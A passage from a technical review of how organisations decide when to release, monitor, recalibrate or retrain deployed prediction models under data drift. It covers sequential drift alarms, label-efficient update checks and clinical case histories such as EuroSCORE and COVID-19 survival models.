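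Feng then replayed two sets of real records. For MIMIC-IV, which holds intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, a simulated developer retrained a model every quarter to predict deaths in hospital. Over about ten years, the risk of the locked first version rose from 0.08 to 0.10, which was also the penalty for abstaining. Blind approval did best, with an average risk of 0.075, while repeated t-tests and L2A both averaged about 0.08. Dates in the records are randomly shifted to protect patients, which may have hidden some of the drift.

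The second replay used Yelp reviews and a model that predicted each reviewer's star rating from the text. The locked version's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars between 2008 and 2018, passing the penalty of 1 for abstaining. Retraining every month and approving versions by repeated t-tests gave the lowest error, and L2A came close.

In both replays, a simpler policy did at least as well as L2A. The case for L2A is that an organisation could not have known beforehand which simple policy to choose, and that blind approval has no protection against a bad update. L2A's protection helped only in simulations, where Feng designed the drift to stay within the assumed bound. The locked model got steadily worse in both replays, which supports updating in some form.

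### What abstention means in L2A

L2A abstains at random, so difficult cases are no more likely to go to the fallback than easy ones. If its abstention rate is 30 percent, it switches off the whole model for 30 percent of cases.

In the clinic with 10,000 patients, Chow's rule sent 3,800 to a reviewer and cut the total loss from 26,800 to 13,800. Sending 3,800 patients at random would cut it only to about 24,200, because most of the reviews would go to patients whom the software could safely clear. However, random referral gives the clinic a fair sample of all its patients, including those about whom the software is confidently wrong. An organisation could combine the methods by using L2A to choose the version and a case-by-case rule to choose what to refer, but Feng's experiments do not test this.

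Like adaptive conformal inference, L2A needs outcomes to be known quickly, so it would not suit breast screening. The labels must also be correct and come from a representative sample in every period. The method tracks a single measure of loss, so a rise in specificity could mask a fall in sensitivity. It also assumes that the abstention cost is constant, although human reviewers may get slower or make more mistakes as referrals increase.

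### Paying only for disagreements

Labels are often the most expensive part of testing an update. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, reduces the number of labels needed by running the old and new versions on the same cases and checking the true outcome only where their answers differ. When the answers match, both versions are right or both are wrong, so the case cannot affect the difference between their error rates.

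Suppose two versions disagree on 300 of 10,000 cases, and the new one is right on 160 of these and the old one on 140. The new version makes 20 fewer errors, a difference of 0.2 percentage points, regardless of the outcomes in the other 9,700 cases. The method needs even fewer labels if it labels only a random sample of the disagreements and weights the results to correct for the sampling.

Some updates can be approved without labels. If two versions disagree on fewer than 1 percent of cases, their error rates cannot differ by more than one percentage point, whatever the true outcomes are. The method estimates the disagreement rate from unlabelled cases and certifies the update once the upper bound on that rate is below the tolerance.

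Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of old and new models, including 70 pairs of language models. With a tolerance of one point, 56 percent of the harmless updates passed without any labels. Harmless updates that disagreed too often with the old model to pass this way needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when labelling every case. In the main experiment, the method raised an alarm on 651 of the 660 runs where the update lost at least two points, and on none of the 2,406 runs where the update was no worse.

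Disagreement was a poor measure of harm. Storing a model's weights at lower precision hardly changed its errors, while halving the rank of the weights, another compression method, lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points.

Under drift, the difference between two versions can change during the test. In simulations, the method's 95 percent interval missed the moving average difference at some point in 6.4 percent of runs with gradual drift and 15.9 percent of runs with sudden bursts. Balachandran then restarted the calculation every 2,000 cases. The new intervals failed in 0.01 percent of these 2,000-case windows under gradual drift and 6.5 percent under bursts. Without restarting, the intervals failed in 6.3 and 15.6 percent of runs, respectively.

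Restarting clearly helped under gradual drift, where about one window in 8,580 failed. The result for bursts is less convincing because the two percentages measure different things. Each run contained 20 windows, so a failure rate of 6.5 percent per window means about 560 failures over 429 runs, or more than one per run. An organisation that acted on every window could therefore still make many mistakes.

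The certificate also covers only the comparison between versions. If drift doubles the error rate of both and they still give the same answers, the update passes without any labels. Detecting that kind of failure requires alarms on the model already in use. The basic method also does not detect changes in stated probabilities that leave the answer the same, so calibration could get worse unnoticed. Balachandran offers an extension for score-based losses that bounds the possible harm by how far the scores have moved.

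Like Sun and colleagues, Balachandran divides one error budget among all future updates. Balachandran claims that this rules out bio-creep, but the budget only limits the chance of a false certificate. A correct certificate allows an update to be slightly worse than the version it replaces, so the hospital's ten updates, each losing half a point, could all pass with correct certificates. Preventing this would require comparing each candidate with every version approved so far, as BAC does, which means keeping the old versions available to run on new cases.

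## Tests of drift alarms

After approving a version, an organisation can monitor it with a drift alarm, a test that runs on the deployed model and signals when the release policy may have stopped working. An alarm can serve as a revision trigger if the organisation agrees in advance how to respond.

### What an alarm can monitor

Alarms can monitor a model's inputs, its scores, its calibration or the losses that follow from its decisions.

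| Signal | Example at the clinic | Needs outcomes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Patients' ages | No | A change in the risk that goes with given inputs |
| Scores | Share of patients the software clears | No | The same, and any change that leaves the overall spread of scores alone |
| Calibration | Share of patients at a stated 5 percent who are sick | Yes | Worse ranking, if the average in each group stays right |
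| Realised loss | Missed patients and needless treatments | Yes | Whether better estimates would reduce the loss |

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) compares alarms that monitor data with alarms that monitor errors. Those that monitor data need no labels but are more prone to false alarms. Those that monitor errors relate directly to performance, but they need labels and can react to noise. EDDM, an early error-based method from 2006, tracks the average number of cases between consecutive errors. It signals drift when this average plus two standard deviations falls below 90 percent of the highest past value of that sum. Random clusters of errors can also shorten the gap between errors, so EDDM tends to give false alarms on noisy data.

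Many input changes are harmless, because the new cases may be easier or the model may already be right about them. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated a classifier for a population in which 25 percent of cases were positive, then changed that share. Their set-up implies an error rate of 12.7 percent at the original share, 8.7 percent when 10 percent of cases are positive, 16.7 percent when 40 percent are, and 26 percent when 75 percent are. An alarm that monitors the mix of cases could go off for all three changes, but only the change to 75 percent raises the error rate by more than five percentage points, the rise they treated as significant.

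Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the chosen loss. When the share of positive cases falls to 10 percent, the classifier makes fewer mistakes but its stated probabilities become too high. A clinic that uses only the classifier's decisions could ignore the inflated probabilities, but they would matter to a clinic that sends patients to review at a stated risk of 2 percent.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also monitored the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. This score can rise because outcomes have become harder to predict, even if the model remains perfectly calibrated. For such a model, the score is 0.0475 when every patient has a 5 percent risk and 0.25 when every patient has a 50 percent risk.

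### Why repeating an ordinary test causes false alarms

An ordinary test set to a 5 percent false-alarm rate has that rate only if the organisation runs it once, on a sample of a size fixed in advance. Errors build up over repeated tests, as they do over successive updates. A clinic that tests fresh data every month at this rate has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes.

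Adding new cases to the old ones and testing again also raises the chance of a false alarm, although more slowly than testing separate sets of cases, because successive tests share data. Podkopaev and Ramdas generated sequences of up to 1,000 outcomes with a constant rate of 60 percent and repeatedly calculated an ordinary lower bound at a 10 percent error level. A single check gave false alarms in no more than 10 percent of sequences, but under continuous monitoring the share with at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10 percent.

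Dividing the permitted error among the checks restores the guarantee. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this with the same shrinking shares that Sun and colleagues give to successive updates. The division does not account for how much data the checks share, so the resulting bounds were looser than those of a method designed for continuous monitoring, and looser bounds delay alarms.

### A confidence sequence for deployed risk

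The method designed for continuous monitoring uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability. An organisation can check the bounds after each case and stop at any time without weakening the guarantee.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to use the same running measure of evidence as Cho and Sun's release rule. Suppose the clinic wants to know whether the error rate is above 10 percent. It starts the evidence at 1, then multiplies it by 2.8 after each error and by 0.8 after each correct decision. If the true error rate is 10 percent, these factors average 1, so the evidence has at most a 2.5 percent chance of ever reaching 40. If the true rate is 30 percent, the evidence typically reaches 40 after about 25 cases, and the clinic can rule out a rate of 10 percent or less. Repeating this for every candidate rate gives a lower bound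 on the true rate. The actual method adjusts the two factors as data arrive.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm works as follows:

1. Before release, the organisation measures the error rate on labelled test cases and calculates an upper bound on the true rate, which they call the source risk.
2. It chooses a tolerance, such as two percentage points, for how much worse the model may get.
3. As labels arrive in use, it updates a lower bound on the deployed risk.
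4. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound on the source risk plus the tolerance.

If each bound has at most a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent. The loss can be any measure with a known maximum, so the clinic could count missed patients more heavily than needless treatments. It could also replace the comparison with a fixed limit, such as an error rate of 20 percent.

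Because the alarm allows for uncertainty about the source risk, it can miss increases larger than the tolerance. If a model made 50 errors in 1,000 test cases, its observed error rate is 5 percent, but the upper bound is about 6.5 percent. With a tolerance of two points, the lower bound on the deployed error rate has to exceed 8.5 percent to trigger the alarm. A rise from 5 to 8 percent exceeds the tolerance but would usually cause no alarm, however long the clinic waited. More test cases before release would narrow the gap between the observed rate and its upper bound.

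Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and monitored it for a 10 percent rise in errors. They fed it images in batches of 50 and repeated each condition 50 times. Of the corruptions they tried, only shifting the digits' position was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest to a person. They also monitored prediction sets for photographs with three levels of fog. Only the thickest fog consistently pushed the rate at which the sets missed the true answer more than five percentage points above the intended rate, and fog did less harm when the sets were larger.

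A comparison alarm, which tests for any departure from exchangeability, gave similar results for a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. It detected nothing when the shift had happened before monitoring began, because the new cases were exchangeable with each other.

### Fast alarms and false alarms

When drift is gradual, the sequential test monitors the average risk since deployment, so a long period of low risk can hide a recent increase. Suppose a model's error rate is 5 percent for the first 10,000 labelled cases and 15 percent after that. The average reaches 10 percent only after another 10,000 cases.

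An organisation can avoid this by starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. It then has to accept occasional false alarms, and the guarantee becomes a minimum average number of cases before one occurs. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, that minimum is 1/δ, which is only 20 cases at the usual 5 percent.

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) compares a confidence sequence built forwards from the first case with another built backwards from the latest. The method signals a change when the two have no value in common. It guarantees an average of at least 1/(2α) cases before a false alarm, where α is the error probability of each sequence. A clinic that labels 20 cases a day, or 7,300 a year, would have to set α at about 0.007 percent to guarantee at most one false alarm a year on average.

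A simpler detector uses only the forward sequence and keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below α. It takes longer to detect a change that comes late in a model's life. After a long stable period, the delay grows roughly with the square root of that period's length.

### How many labels an alarm needs

Even a single test needs many labels when errors are rare. If the old error rate *p*₀ is known exactly, the number of labelled cases needed to detect a rise to *p*₁ is about

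[(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

This normal approximation is for a one-sided test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. The table is for a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day, of which staff label 20 at random.

| Rise in error rate | Labelled cases | Days to collect | Extra errors in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
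| 5% to 8% | 383 | 19 | 575 |
| 1% to 2% | 790 | 40 | 400 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,000 | 400 | 400 |

Labelling 200 cases a day would cut all the detection times and extra errors to a tenth. Any wait for outcomes adds to these times. If it takes 90 days to learn whether a decision was right, the clinic would detect the rise from 5 to 8 percent after 109 days instead of 19, and about 3,300 extra errors would have occurred by then.

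These figures are optimistic because an organisation seldom knows the old error rate exactly. If it had to estimate both rates from samples of equal size, it would need about 830 cases in each to detect a rise from 5 to 8 percent.

Continuous monitoring doesn't necessarily require many more labels. If a clinic knew both rates and chose the best factors for its running evidence, a sequential test at the 5 percent level would take roughly 400 cases on average to detect the same rise. It would also detect the rise eventually, whereas the fixed test misses it one time in five. In practice, the sequential test takes longer because the clinic doesn't know the new rate.

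### Alarms without labels

Label-free alarms avoid this delay by estimating errors from inputs and scores. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's test by training a second model to predict the size of the main model's errors. They use labelled cases to choose a cut-off for the predicted error, flag cases above it as likely large errors, and monitor the share of flagged cases once the main model is in use.

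Suppose the second model flags 12 percent of the labelled cases, correctly flagging 10 percent as large errors and wrongly flagging the other 2 percent. If it later flags 20 percent of cases and false flags are still at most 2 percent of all cases, then at least 18 percent of cases have large errors. The test raises an alarm when the rise from 10 percent is too big to be due to chance.

The false-alarm guarantee depends on the assumption that false flags do not become more common in use. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption does not always hold exactly, but they find only small violations in realistic settings.

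The experiments used thousands of shifts in four datasets, created by leaving certain groups out of the training data and gradually bringing them back. The method detected 83 percent of the harmful shifts, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. Putting the predicted errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test detected 67 percent, and 41 percent of those alarms were false. The comparison is not exact because harm was defined separately for each method, based on what it would have detected with the true errors. The second model predicted error size poorly, but the method only needs it to separate large errors from small ones.

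The results were weaker for naturally occurring shifts. The researchers trained income models on 2014 census data from one American state and tested them on data from other states and later years. The method detected 48 percent of harmful shifts, on average 427 cases after they began, and only 1.9 percent of its alarms were false. The original test, when applied to predicted errors, detected 1 percent of harmful shifts. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

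*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) instead requires evidence that the model is still accurate enough to use. The filter compares a labelled test set with an unlabelled sample from where the model would be used. It uses 12 signals, such as the highest class probability, to estimate the probability that each answer is right, then averages these estimates for each dataset. It returns "suitable" only if a non-inferiority test shows that estimated accuracy has not fallen by more than a set margin. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", which amounts to abstaining from a decision on whether to release that version.

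The researchers ran nearly 29,000 tests on satellite images of land use, with a margin of zero and a 5 percent significance level. The filter never returned "suitable" in the about 8,400 tests where accuracy had fallen by more than three percentage points, but it often returned "inconclusive" when accuracy had risen by less than three points. The tests reused 46 groups of images and three trained models in many combinations, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

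The filter's error guarantee requires its accuracy estimates to be about equally reliable on old and new data. If the estimates are four points too high on the new data and one point too high on the old, a five-point margin has to shrink to two. Finding these errors requires a small labelled sample from the new setting, which the experiments did not use. The filter is a one-off test, so an organisation that ran it every week would need to correct for repeated testing.

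Neither method can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes that leaves the inputs unchanged. When the true risk in the clinic's 1 percent group rose to 4 percent, the patients' records and scores looked the same as before, so a label-free alarm would give the same result.

### Labels under abstention

Abstention affects which cases get labels. When the software abstains, the clinic sends the patient to a reviewer and gets a reliable diagnosis. Patients the clinic clears may never return, or may go to another hospital when they get worse. The clinic therefore learns more about the cases the software did not decide than about the patients it cleared, for whom an error would go unnoticed.

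This is why the clinic's reviews missed the drift in the 1 percent group. The share of reviewed patients who were sick stayed at 10.3 percent (390 of 3,800), while the share of automatic decisions that were wrong rose from 1.3 to 4.2 percent.

Abstention can also make risk appear to drift. When the clinic cut its workload by raising the lower review cut-off from 2 to 6 percent, only the 800 patients in the 30 percent group still went to review. The share of reviewed patients who were sick rose to 30 percent, although the patients had not changed. An alarm based on reviewed cases would have gone off because of the new cut-off.

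The remedy is again to audit a random sample of accepted cases. By the formula above, detecting the rise from 1.3 to 4.2 percent would take about 150 audits, though the approximation is rough for so few errors. Auditing 5 percent of the clinic's 6,200 accepted patients would provide 310 audits.

Each audited patient stands for 20 accepted ones, so the clinic has to count each audited case 20 times when it estimates figures for all patients. In the original population, 12 of the 310 audited patients would be sick on average, along with 390 of the reviewed patients. The estimate is then 390 + 12 × 20 = 630 out of 10,000, or 6.3 percent. Pooling the two groups without weights would give 402 out of 4,110, or 9.8 percent, which is too high.

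The cases to audit must be chosen at random, at least within groups defined beforehand. Auditing the least confident accepted cases may find more errors per hour of work, but it does not fairly estimate the error rate among the confident ones. The malware analysts in Herzog and colleagues' simulation labelled the apps the classifier was least certain about. Those labels may be useful for retraining, but an alarm based on them alone would, like the clinic's reviews, miss errors among the confident cases.

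Auditors also need to find out what is true in each case, not just whether they would have made the same decision. If they see the software's answer first, they may be inclined to agree with it.

### Alarms that lead to action

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) presents Drift2Act, a method for deciding whether a system may keep operating. It samples recent cases uniformly at random, waits for their labels and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is within the limit, the system continues, perhaps with a simple correction such as recalibration. Otherwise, the system hands cases to a fallback until it can return to an earlier version or retrain.

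Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm sounds only when the evidence shows that the risk is too high, while Drift2Act stops the system unless the evidence shows that the risk is acceptable. Suppose the limit is 20 percent and 12 of 100 sampled decisions are wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to a single check, gives a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of 24 percent, so the alarm would not sound, but Drift2Act would use the fallback. If 48 of 400 decisions were wrong, the upper bound would be 18 percent and the system could continue. Requiring proof of safety therefore means collecting more labels or accepting unnecessary handovers.

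Lamaakal and colleagues tested several responses on a stream of tissue slides from different hospitals. Labels arrived 50 steps late, and the limit on the error rate was 20 percent.

| Response | Cost | Violations | Steps to detect | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 22 | 210 |
| Abstain on uncertain cases | 9.8 | 14 | 24 | 160 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 35 | 96 |
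| Adapt continuously | 58.0 | 3 | 18 | 74 |
| Drift2Act without the upper bound | 18.7 | 7 | 19 | 98 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 20 | 62 |

Drift2Act detected drift sooner than three of the other policies but slightly later than the other two. Detection took fewer steps than labels took to arrive, so the first warning probably came from unlabelled signals, which all the policies shared. Drift2Act's larger advantage came from its response to the warning. Abstaining on uncertain cases alone prevented many violations but left 14, possibly because some of the errors under drift were confident ones. On two other streams, Drift2Act had one violation and none, compared with 27 and 19 for abstention alone.

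The researchers chose the weights behind the cost figures, such as 0.05 units per label and 1 unit for adapting the model, so a hospital where each label requires a biopsy could get a different ranking. The guarantee covers average risk over a recent window and may not cover a brief rise in risk or one confined to a small group.

Some policies use different signals to choose between recalibration and retraining. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested one on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. The policy does nothing when input drift is low. When drift is moderate, it recalibrates if calibration error is high. When drift is severe, it retrains, and also recalibrates if either calibration or discrimination has failed. Compared with retraining every year, the policy they selected cut the cost of retraining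 by about 73 percent and made performance more stable, but discrimination was modestly worse.

Because the rule checks input drift first, it does nothing when borrowers look the same but default more often, even if its own figures show that calibration has failed. An organisation that has the outcomes could drop the input check and respond directly to failed calibration. The researchers also derived the drift thresholds from values across the whole test period, which a lender could not have known in advance.

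### Enough data to retrain

After an alarm, an organisation has to decide how long to collect new data before retraining. If it retrains too soon, the new model may fit noise, but while it waits, the old model or the fallback has to handle every case.

*When to Retrain After Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) proposes CALIPER, a method for data such as sensor readings, where each reading helps to predict the next. CALIPER forecasts the latest reading from similar past ones and repeats this with increasing weight on the closest matches. If the forecasts keep improving as that weight increases, and enough close matches remain, CALIPER classes the new data as containing a pattern stable enough to learn. This check does not require retraining the main model.

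No fixed amount of retraining data worked well on every dataset. The researchers compared retraining on 128, 512 and 2,048 readings after each alarm. For a simple neural network, 512 gave the best accuracy on data from a simulated chemical plant but the worst on recordings of human movement. CALIPER usually came close to the best fixed size. On the movement data, its squared error was about 7, compared with 413 for continuous small updates, but small updates were slightly better for a larger network on data from cars.

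The method assumes sudden drift, and the link between its test and successful retraining is partly heuristic. It also depends on the next reading arriving promptly, so it is a poor fit for a clinic that waits months for diagnoses.

A clinic can roughly estimate how much the odds have changed by counting sick patients. Suppose all the odds have tripled and the clinic learns the true outcome for 20 randomly chosen patients a day. After 20 days it has 400 outcomes, enough to estimate the change in odds to within a factor of about 1.4 either way. This is adequate for a first correction of the intercept, and this kind of drift requires correcting only the intercept. The clinic would need about 81 days to reach the 200 sick patients that Van Calster and colleagues cite for a precise calibration curve.

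Retraining the whole model could take even longer, and the new version needs separate cases for certification. Showing that its selective risk is at most 1 percent would take about 480 more patients, or 24 days, even if it made no mistakes. The clinic could recalibrate first and send more patients to review while it collects those cases.

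## Records of clinical risk models over time

When all the odds tripled at the invented clinic, correcting one number repaired every estimate. Hospital records that run for ten years or more show similar drift. In the best-known cases, models still ranked patients about as well as before, but their stated risks became less accurate, so recalibration could repair much of the damage. The records also show complications absent from the invented clinic. An update can help most patients without helping a minority, and clinicians who act on a risk estimate change the outcome needed to check it.

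### EuroSCORE

EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery from factors such as age, heart function and type of operation. Researchers built it in 1999 from the records of 14,781 patients at 128 centres in eight European countries, according to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*. They added a logistic version in 2003 because the original tended to underestimate risk for the sickest patients.

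Over the next decade the error went the other way. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, summarise a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland:

| | Start of period (2001) | End of period (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Patients who died in hospital | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Observed ÷ stated | 0.73 | 0.37 |

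The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline. Stated risk rose because patients were older and more had recently had a heart attack. Deaths fell while anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved, and those improvements may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers 2002 to 2016, found the same divergence. Among patients in their seventies, average stated risk rose from 7.9 to 10.6 percent while hospital deaths fell from 5.1 to 3.0 percent.

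If the overestimate was proportionally the same for everyone, a stated risk of 10 percent corresponded to a true risk of about 7.3 percent at the start of the British and Irish study and 3.7 percent at the end. A surgeon who refused to operate above a stated risk of 10 percent would have turned away patients with a lower true risk each year. Comparisons between hospitals would also have been misleading. In the last year, a hospital with average patients and a 5 percent death rate would have appeared to do a third better than expected, although its death rate was nearly twice the average.

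EuroSCORE II came out in 2012, 13 years after the original, using data on 22,381 patients. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, contrast this gap with the yearly updates to QRISK, the British cardiovascular model. They also point out that even a new model starts out of date. If an outcome becomes steadily more common during five years of data collection, the model is calibrated to the middle of that period. EuroSCORE 3 has recently appeared, according to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*.

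### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

EuroSCORE is a simple regression model, and a more flexible model might stay accurate for longer. Sharon Davis and colleagues trained models to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003. They tested the models on admissions up to 2012. Guan and colleagues count seven models in the study, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks.

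Van Calster and colleagues report that all of the models increasingly overestimated risk, while their AUCs stayed at about 0.75. The share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 percent, even though patients grew older and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes. Guan and colleagues attribute the drift partly to this lower rate and partly to changes in how the inputs related to the outcome, so correcting the intercept would not have removed all of the drift.

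A model's ranking of patients by risk can also get worse over time. The same review describes four models that predict hospital deaths, tested on 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. They remained useful for more than a year but gradually performed worse on measures including the AUC.

Davis's group went on to develop an alarm for calibration, called a dynamic calibration curve. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, describe how it works:

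1. A curve converts each stated risk into the risk observed among recent patients. Every new outcome shifts the curve slightly.
2. The gap between a patient's stated risk and the curve is the calibration error for that patient.
3. A drift detector called Adwin follows these errors and raises an alarm only if they grow.
4. Adwin also returns a window of recent patients. A statistical test on that window chooses the smallest adequate change, which may be no change, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, or a more flexible curve.

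A procedure like this could provide the advance agreement on recalibration that the invented clinic needed to justify moving its cut-off.

### When to update, and how much

An organisation can leave a model alone, update it on a schedule, or update it when the calibration error passes a limit. With either kind of update, it can correct only the intercept, correct both the intercept and slope, or refit every coefficient.

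In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021), Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel compared these choices for a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted it to 2,853 American patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8 percent died, and tested it on 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015, of whom 13.2 percent died. The table shows the results of updating the model every quarter, using patients from either the latest quarter or the latest eight quarters. A lower Brier score is better, and the ideal calibration slope is 1.

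| Update | Brier score, one quarter of data | Slope | Brier score, eight quarters of data | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 0.113 | 0.76 | 0.113 | 0.80 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.77 | 0.113 | 0.92 |
| Full refit | 0.118 | 0.02 | 0.113 | 0.76 |
| A statistical test decides | 0.116 | 0.12 | 0.114 | 0.64 |

Refitting on one quarter failed because an average quarter had only about 60 deaths from which to estimate 15 coefficients. The resulting slope of 0.02 means that differences in stated risk between patients had almost no relation to their outcomes. With eight quarters of data, refitting did as well as recalibration on the Brier score, but no better. Using a statistical test to select the update halved the number of updates, but led to a full refit five times out of 12 when only one quarter of data was available.

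The frequency of updates mattered less than their size. Three corrections to the intercept, one every two years, gave a Brier score of 0.114, compared with 0.113 for 24 quarterly corrections.

The timing in these tests was somewhat optimistic. The researchers updated the model on one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, but a real transplant programme would have to wait a year to learn who had survived. The model also ranked patients poorly under every approach they tried, with an AUC of about 0.6.

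Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, developed models of 28-day survival from 7,346 COVID-19 patients admitted to New York-area hospitals in the first weeks of the pandemic. They then followed 25,677 later patients until spring 2022. Over that time, the share who died fell from 23 to 11 percent. The system allowed a delay for outcomes, then checked the latest 2,000 patients after every 500 new ones. It updated the model only when the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded three percentage points.

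| Update | Regression model: average gap | AUC | Boosted trees: average gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 0.758 | 10.9 points | 0.762 |
| Intercept | 2.1 | 0.753 | 1.5 | 0.759 |
| Intercept and slope | 1.6 | 0.755 | 1.6 | 0.759 |
| Refit, same inputs | 1.4 | 0.749 | 1.5 | 0.749 |
| Refit, inputs chosen again | 1.9 | 0.758 | 1.7 | 0.736 |

Correcting the intercept alone removed more than four-fifths of the error in both models. The slight fall in AUC after recalibration is probably an artefact. Recalibration keeps patients in the same order within one period, but these AUCs also compare patients from different periods, whose risk estimates the system had adjusted by different amounts.

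Updating the model would also have improved decisions. Over a wide range of thresholds, using the model without updates was worse than treating everybody alike, while using the updated models was generally better.

Neither study settles whether a trigger is better than a schedule. Levy and colleagues updated one version of a logistic regression model at every step, regardless of its error. Its average gap was 2.4 points, compared with 1.5 for triggered recalibration, but that version used a different, Bayesian updating method, which may explain the difference. The advantage of a trigger is clearer when nothing has changed, because unnecessary updates can harm a model.

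### When updating makes a model worse

*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (Tanner, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation with no drift, in which 5 percent of people had the event each year. The researchers fitted a model to 10,000 people, updated it every quarter, and repeated the simulation 600 times. Updating left the ranking about the same, but the calibration intercept and slope ended up further from their targets than when the model was left unchanged.

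The likely reason is that each update used less data, so it replaced a good estimate with a noisier one. The original model's training data contained about 500 events. A quarter's data contained about 125 events when the researchers followed a stable group of 10,000 people, and only about 25 when they followed 1,000 new people each month.

Simple recalibration was also limited when the simulation introduced a new treatment. The original model had no input for that treatment, so correcting the intercept could not distinguish treated from untreated patients. Refitting improved the ranking of patients by risk, as did Bayesian updating, which combines the previous coefficients with the new data. In one version, a small group with another illness also received the treatment. There were then often too few events to refit the model, and recalibration gave better calibration than trying to refit.

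Temporary drift is harder still. Tanner and colleagues applied the methods to a model of COVID-19 deaths among a million people in the United Kingdom. The table converts their calibration intercepts into approximate ratios of observed to predicted deaths, so 1 is ideal:

| Updated on | Tested on | No update | Intercept | Refit | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2020 | August–October 2020 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
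| August–October 2020 | November 2020–January 2021 | 1.8 | 24 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| November 2020–January 2021 | February–April 2021 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A model recalibrated on the quiet late summer of 2020 predicted about one twenty-fourth as many deaths as occurred that winter. Refitting and Bayesian updating did far better in that period, probably because they could add the local infection rate as an input. In the final period, all three updated models did worse than the model from spring 2020. An organisation whose risks vary in waves or seasons therefore needs an input that tracks those changes, or data from a longer period, because the latest quarter may differ greatly from the next.

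### What a population-wide trigger misses

All these policies rely on a model's performance across all patients. Davis and colleagues tested whether this protects subgroups, using data from 1.74 million operations at Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained random forests on 2013 data to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tracked the models from 2014 to 2023. An alarm that monitored calibration in the whole population led to two updates of the death model, six of the readmission model and four of the pneumonia model.

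The updates kept overall calibration stable, but their effect on differences between groups was erratic:

- The pneumonia model's accuracy fell more for Black patients than for White patients. Updating improved accuracy in both groups but did not close the gap.
- The difference in accuracy between women and men grew in all three original models. Updating brought it back to about its starting size for readmission, reduced the growth for death and made no clear difference for pneumonia.
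- The original pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women, so the two groups became more alike. Updating helped men more than women, which made the gap larger again.

The pneumonia calibration result shows why a gap between men and women is an unreliable measure of harm. The gap shrank because men's estimates got worse, and grew because they got better. Accuracy can also mislead. In 2013, accuracy was 9 to 13 percentage points higher for women than for men, yet the share of cases the models caught at the common threshold was lower for women, by 14 points for readmission and 18 points for pneumonia. Complications were less common among women, so a model could be right about most women while missing many of those who had complications.

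Population-wide triggers can therefore miss drift in a subgroup, largely because a small subgroup has little effect on the average. Women had 9 percent of the operations. If their estimates became wrong by five points while men's stayed correct, the average error would rise by less than half a point. A three-point limit like the one for the COVID-19 models would not be reached until the error among women was about 33 points. The study did not examine whether any patients were harmed, since it measured predictions and not the care people received. The COVID-19 models, by contrast, differed little by sex, race or ethnicity after their updates.

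Separate triggers for each group would need a lot of data. The study had about 3,700 operations on women per quarter, with fewer than 40 deaths, far short of the 200 events suggested for a precise calibration curve. The study excluded racial groups other than Black and White because their numbers were too small. A hospital with much less data would have to pool several years or accept that it could detect only large errors.

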